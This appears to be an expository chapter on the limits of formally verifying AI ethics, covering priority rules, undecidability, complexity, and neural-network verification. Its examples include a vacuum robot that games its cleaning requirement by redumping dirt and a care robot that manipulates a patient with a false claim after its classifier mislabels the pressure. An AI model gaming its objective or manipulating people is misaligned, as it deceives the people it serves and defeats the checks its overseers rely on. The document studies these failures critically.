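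Taken literally, the three-part rule in Dennis's slides produces a cycle here. Q is worse than P, because their gravest violations are equal and Q has more violations. R is worse than Q for the same reason. But P is worse than R, because both harm a patient, and once that shared violation is ignored, P's lie is graver than anything R does. Drechsler and Plump's rule instead ranks Q best, then R, then P.

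The aircraft avoids this problem because no two of its four principles are equally grave. If the list were longer and some principles were equally grave, its designers would have to prove that a best plan always exists before they could prove that the agent picks it. The robot with three tasks needed an assumption for this reason.

Drechsler and Plump also want to apply their comparison to sequences of actions, since many requirements are about order or timing. One of their examples is

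always (dangerous_action → authorized)

which requires the system to have permission before it does anything dangerous. A program could check a whole sequence against such formulas and count the violations as before.

### How many of the five properties do these methods reach?

Most proofs about working agents establish optimality. They show that the aircraft and the robot governor choose an option such that no other available option ranks higher, under a ranking that somebody supplied. These proofs apply to what the agent believes or calculates, in models with a handful of options.

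Theorem provers can also establish logical consistency, at least for a set of written rules. Mermet and Simon's method helps by turning conflicting rules into requirements that an agent can meet, provided only one order of priority applies at a time.

None of this work proves stability. Upreti and colleagues' conditions need a distance between contexts, or probabilities for the facts, but the verified agents mostly reason with facts that are either true or false. The robot governor comes closest. It treats two tasks as tied under a law if both are good enough, for example if neither brings the person within 1.5 metres of danger. Bremner and colleagues added these thresholds so that small changes in sensor readings would affect the robot less. But a change in a reading from 1.51 to 1.49 metres can still alter the governor's choice, and the proof doesn't limit how often this happens.

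The question of convergence doesn't arise, because the verified rankings are fixed. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns its users' priorities and writes them as explicit rules. It could then verify itself again after each change and warn people if the new priorities gave the wrong result in standard scenarios. This check would have to be much faster than the one for the robot governor, which took about three days for each property with only three tasks.

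These proofs reflect only the judgment of the people who write them. When Dennis and Fisher checked that the aircraft avoids the road if it can land in an empty field, they had already decided that this was right. Hardly anyone would disagree, and a few such cases are a sensible test. But alignment with human judgment requires comparing the agent's decisions with those of a specified group of people, which these proofs don't do.

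## What does a proof of ethical correctness leave unproved?

The proof that a robot governor always picks a task works only if its comparisons of tasks never run in a circle. Every proof about an agent in the real world rests on assumptions like this one. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of such theorems:

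If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

An agent with such a proof can still do harm if the assumption φ is false or ψ is the wrong property to require.

Suppose a verifier proves that the care robot tells the doctor whenever a missed dose is more than 40% likely to be dangerous. The proof assumes that the hospital's list of each patient's medicines is up to date. One patient's new heart drug is missing from the list, so the robot puts the chance of danger at 10% and does not tell the doctor. The theorem is still true, because it covers only hospitals whose lists are up to date.

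Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

The two faults can also combine. Suppose ψ requires the robot to send an alert, and φ specifies that only the doctor sees alerts. If alerts actually appear on a screen in the corridor, sending one satisfies ψ but reveals the patient's secret to the whole ward.

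More proof can't correct a flawed ψ. Russell and colleagues point out that "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition, so there is no straightforward way to prove that meeting ψ leads to desirable behaviour. Any such definition would be another specification, which could itself be wrong. Stakeholders can also approve a flawed ψ, as the designers of the smart home did when they approved rules that kept people inside during a fire.

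Designers can also make a proof easier by assuming more. If they assume that no patient ever asks for secrecy, they can prove that the robot never breaks a confidence.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

The program that Drechsler and Plump describe receives each possible action with a set of yes-or-no labels, such as whether the action violates autonomy. They acknowledge that the program can work only with these labels and does not establish that the labels describe a real conversation correctly. Something else has to turn the conversation into labels, and usually nobody has verified that it does so correctly, a problem called the abstraction gap.

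In one example, an assistant can steer a user with misleading emotional pressure, or it can state the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The pressure violates respect for autonomy (priority 70) and non-manipulation (priority 60), so the program chooses the second option. If the labels wrongly describe the pressure as harmless, the program cannot detect the error.

Suppose the care robot is trying to get a patient to take her medicine. It can tell her, falsely, that her daughter will never forgive her if she ends up in hospital again. Or it can explain the risk, which takes so long that it misses a visit it promised to another patient. Missing the visit breaks a commitment, and keeping commitments has priority 30.

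| | Correct labels | Labels from a classifier that misses the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the daughter | Violates autonomy (70) and non-manipulation (60) | No violations |
| Explain the risk | Breaks a commitment (30) | Breaks a commitment (30) |
| What the program chooses | Explain the risk | Mention the daughter |

The program compares the labels correctly in both columns, so a proof about the comparison holds in both.

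Even a low error rate can cause a lot of harm, because the program selects the action with the least serious violations. Suppose a planner generates 20 manipulative sentences and one honest explanation, and the classifier misses each manipulative sentence independently with a probability of 2%. The chance that it misses at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the honest explanation always breaks some minor commitment, the robot will manipulate the patient in about a third of these conversations.

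Drechsler and Plump compare the abstraction gap to hardware verification, where a proof covers the model of a circuit but not mistakes in the model. This comparison slightly understates the problem in ethics. An engineer can check whether a wire carries a "1" by measuring the voltage, but no instrument measures manipulation. Verifying the classifier would require a precise statement of which sentences are manipulative, and people disagree about that too.

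### A question no program can always answer

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a kind of moral choice that always has a right answer, though no program can find it in every case. An engineer with a criminal past, who says she has reformed, delivers the software for a railway switch, along with its complete source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe, and keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a trolley towards workers on a closed track.

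Nothing is hidden from the guard, and the code alone determines what it should do. But the engineer could have written the software like this:

1. Store some other program, B.
2. When a signal arrives, count its length, n.
3. Run B for n steps.
4. If B finishes within those steps, send the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise, leave the switch alone.

The software is dangerous for some signal if B eventually finishes, and safe if B runs forever. Suppose B searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists, and the guard would have to find out to know whether to release the engineer.

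B could be any program at all, so a guard that always judged correctly could also tell, for every program, whether it finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a program H can tell whether any given program finishes on any given input.
2. Write a program D that takes a program's code and asks H whether that program finishes when it receives its own code as input. If H answers yes, D loops forever. If H answers no, D stops.
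3. Give D its own code. If D finishes, H must have answered yes, so D loops forever. If D doesn't finish, H must have answered no, so D stops.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so H can't exist.

The guard can discover some dangerous software by trying one signal after another until a trolley goes the wrong way. But if the software is safe, the search never ends and an innocent engineer stays in custody. Englert and colleagues don't claim that a human guard would do better.

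Rice's theorem is more general. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which uses a similar trick. The proof starts with a program that has the property and modifies it to run some other program to the end before doing anything else. The modified program behaves like the original only if the other program finishes.

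### What undecidability means for a particular robot

Turing's theorem on the halting problem shows only that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. A verifier can still prove that a particular program always finishes, such as the care robot's, which calculates 10p − 4 and compares it with 0. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) goes further than the theorem when it concludes that there is "a fundamental limitation inherent in all computational systems, including artificial agents", and that machines can't determine in advance whether they will find a solution or search indefinitely.

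If the switch's signals had a maximum length, the guard could in principle try every one. Similarly, the halting problem did not prevent the model checker from verifying the aircraft's agent, because the checker dealt with one program and a limited number of situations.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They point out that people can still build models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and they want developers to make alignment part of the architecture from the start. This seems right, but someone also has to prove that combining approved parts preserves alignment, since each of the smart home's rules looked harmless on its own.

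The general result may be narrower than it looks. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral.

Englert and colleagues recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. This avoids the guard's problem, because checking a finished proof is a routine task that always ends. The guard would accept the software only if the engineer's proof was valid. The guard would reject some safe software that lacks a proof, but that is usually a much smaller mistake than installing dangerous software.

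An agent that rewrites itself would also need to prove that its successor's reasoning can be trusted. Russell and colleagues note that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove this in the obvious way about systems like itself unless it is inconsistent. So a proof that the original agent is ethically correct may not extend to its successor.

### How many plans can an agent compare?

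A computer may take too long in practice to answer a question that it can answer in principle. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how quickly the work grows when agents try to follow the main moral theories. Suppose an agent may perform any of its available actions, each at most once, and wants the combination with the best outcome. Stenseke gives the figures for four actions, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

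| Actions available | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that evaluated a billion plans per second would need about 210 years for the last entry.

The agent needs to check every plan only if a plan's value can be unrelated to the values of its actions. If a plan's value is the sum of the values of its actions, the agent can take every action with a positive value, which requires 20 evaluations instead of a million. Most real decisions probably fall in between. For example, waking a patient and giving her a dose may each be good but useless in the wrong order, and the value of either depends little on the lights in the corridor.

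Predicting outcomes is hard too. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events depend on which others, together with their probabilities. Computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, roughly meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. Stenseke reports that even finding approximate answers is NP-hard in general. Planning over an unlimited future with only partial information is undecidable.

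Stenseke's conclusion that "perfect moral machines are impossible" is too strong if it means that no machine could choose perfectly in a limited job. The results describe the worst case among problems of unlimited size, and many of them rule out efficient methods only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Some networks are easy, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the previous one. Stenseke also accepts that the results may have limited relevance to many real systems.

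In an open-ended setting, a verifier can't realistically hope to prove ψ if ψ requires the agent to find the best possible action. ψ might instead require the agent to pick the best of the plans it considered, or one within 5% of the best. The proof about the aircraft is of the first kind, so if the planner omits a safe field, the agent can satisfy the theorem and still land on the road.

### Looking wide or looking far

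Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe a trade-off that any agent with a limited budget faces. Breadth, b, is the number of people or groups the agent distinguishes plus the number of connections between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead that it predicts. Their simplified model of the cost is

cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. With a fixed budget, an agent that distinguishes more people can't look as far ahead. When the budget is large compared with αb, the greatest affordable depth is roughly proportional to b^(−1/p). If p is 1, doubling the breadth halves the depth. If p is 2, it cuts the depth by about 29%.

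The worked example is a small online community with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the two sides. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions cause resentment, which fades slowly and spreads through the group. The table shows the total value of each choice when the moderator looks different distances ahead. Values closer to zero are better.

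| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

When the moderator looks two steps ahead, it sanctions the connector too. This is about 0.32 worse in the long run, a loss that Kanwal and colleagues call moral regret. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the moderator puts the connector and the extremists in a single group, it has to treat all three alike, so it can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead it looks.

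A verifier could produce a sound proof that the short-sighted moderator always picks the best option looking two steps ahead, and the moderator would still make the wrong choice.

Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are different ways to use limited computation. In their description, utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, contractualists examine a few people's objections closely, and virtuous people rely on habits they formed earlier. The researchers call these descriptions caricatures, and a deontologist would surely deny that the duty not to kill is a way to reduce computation.

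The framework's cost model leaves out the search over possible sequences of actions, which can grow exponentially, so the real trade-off may be much worse. The framework also assumes that the agent knows the correct measure of welfare, so all of its regret comes from limited resources. If the reversed care robot's scores replaced that measure, the robot would have no regret.

### What can anyone certify about a neural network?

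The proofs so far concern programs whose rules a person can read. A neural network makes its decisions with numerical weights learned from data, and few of these weights mean anything on their own. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the verification of such networks as an open problem. Eleven teams submitted tools to that competition, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

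Each task gives the tool a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In a typical task, the tool has to prove that a network which reads handwritten digits gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a particular one. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, works roughly like this:

1. It calculates a range for each artificial neuron's value, layer by layer, that covers every permitted input.
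2. If the lowest possible score for the right digit is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the property holds.
3. If the ranges are too wide to tell, it splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and tries again with each case.

Repeated splitting can produce an enormous number of cases, so tools often have to stop without an answer. The competition allows up to six hours for a set of related tasks, which might mean 3.6 minutes for each of 100 images. A wrong answer loses 150 points, a right one earns 10, and "unknown" carries no penalty.

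The networks in the competition include ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. VGG16's inclusion shows that people attempt proofs about networks of that size, but not that they can prove every property they want. Large language models commonly have billions of weights, and the properties people want from them are much harder to state.

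These tools mostly certify local stability. For a network that decides whether to alert a doctor, a verifier might prove that no small error in one patient's blood pressure would change the decision. No such guarantee can hold for every possible patient, because a network that alerts in some cases and not in others has to change its decision somewhere between them.

Checking whether a network treats two patients fairly requires comparing two runs of the network. The competition's original language for writing properties couldn't express this comparison, but a new version released in 2026 was designed to allow it. A verifier could use the new version to check whether two patients who differ only in ethnicity ever get different decisions. Even if the network passed, ethnicity could still influence its decisions indirectly, through facts such as a postcode.

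Even stability is difficult to specify for language, because two accounts of the same quarrel can share hardly any words, whereas two images are close if their pixels have similar values. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold moral conflicts from a different point of view, about a quarter of the models' verdicts changed. A certificate that a verdict is stable under tiny numerical changes to one wording wouldn't have ruled out these reversals.

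A smaller gap is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that when a case is very close to the boundary, the result can depend on how the computer runs the network. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another produced a counterexample, and the judges could have accepted both.

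### Why a long run of good answers proves less

Developers of large language models mostly rely on testing samples of cases. If a model handles a long run of randomly chosen cases without a mistake, that is strong evidence about how it will handle future cases of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about how the model will respond to a user who deliberately searches for wording that makes it misbehave, because such a user doesn't choose cases at random. The evidence also applies only to the version the developers tested, so further training can make it out of date.

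A guarantee that a model will learn the right behaviour needs far more data. Stenseke gives a standard formula for the number of examples that is enough for a learner choosing among |H| possible rules:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^112,000,000,000 rules. For an error rate of 1%, the formula requires about 7.8 trillion labelled moral judgments. Russell and colleagues likewise wrote that such bounds need prohibitively large samples to give meaningful guarantees.

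Networks often learn well from much less data, and Stenseke notes that theorists cannot rigorously explain why. The formula shows that the available guarantees are weak, which does not mean that the networks perform badly. But a hospital that trusts a network because similar networks have done well is relying on experience rather than proof.

### Does "proved" help or mislead?

Defenders of verification can reply that a conditional guarantee shows where the remaining doubt lies. Suppose a verifier proves that the care robot meets ψ whenever three assumptions hold, and the hospital estimates how often each one fails:

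- The list of medicines is wrong in 1% of cases.
- The labels on the robot's possible actions are wrong in 2%.
- Somebody other than the doctor sees the alert in 0.1%.

The robot can break ψ only when at least one assumption fails, which happens in at most 3.1% of cases. The hospital also learns to fix the labels first, because better labels could remove most of the risk and more work on the proof would remove none. Without the proof, a failure could come from anywhere in the robot's reasoning, and the hospital would have to test everything at once.

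This is a good reason to want such proofs. The 3.1% figure still depends on estimates from ordinary testing and covers only violations of ψ. If ψ undervalues the patient's autonomy, the robot may wrong her in every case without raising that figure.

People who hear the word "proved" but never see the theorem don't learn of these conditions. A patient who hears that a robot has been "proved to respect autonomy" will probably think that it won't manipulate her. The theorem may establish only that the robot never chooses an action labelled "violates autonomy" when an alternative has no violations. A hospital can avoid most of the confusion by naming the property, publishing the assumptions in plain language and never advertising the robot as "proved ethical". Some patients will still remember only the word "proved", and staff may check the robot less carefully because of it.

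Impossibility results can also mislead people. Englert and colleagues worry that a government whose autonomous weapon broke the laws of war could dismiss the failure as "provably unavoidable". The halting problem shows that no program can judge every possible case correctly, but it doesn't show that this weapon had to fail in this case or that anybody had to deploy it.
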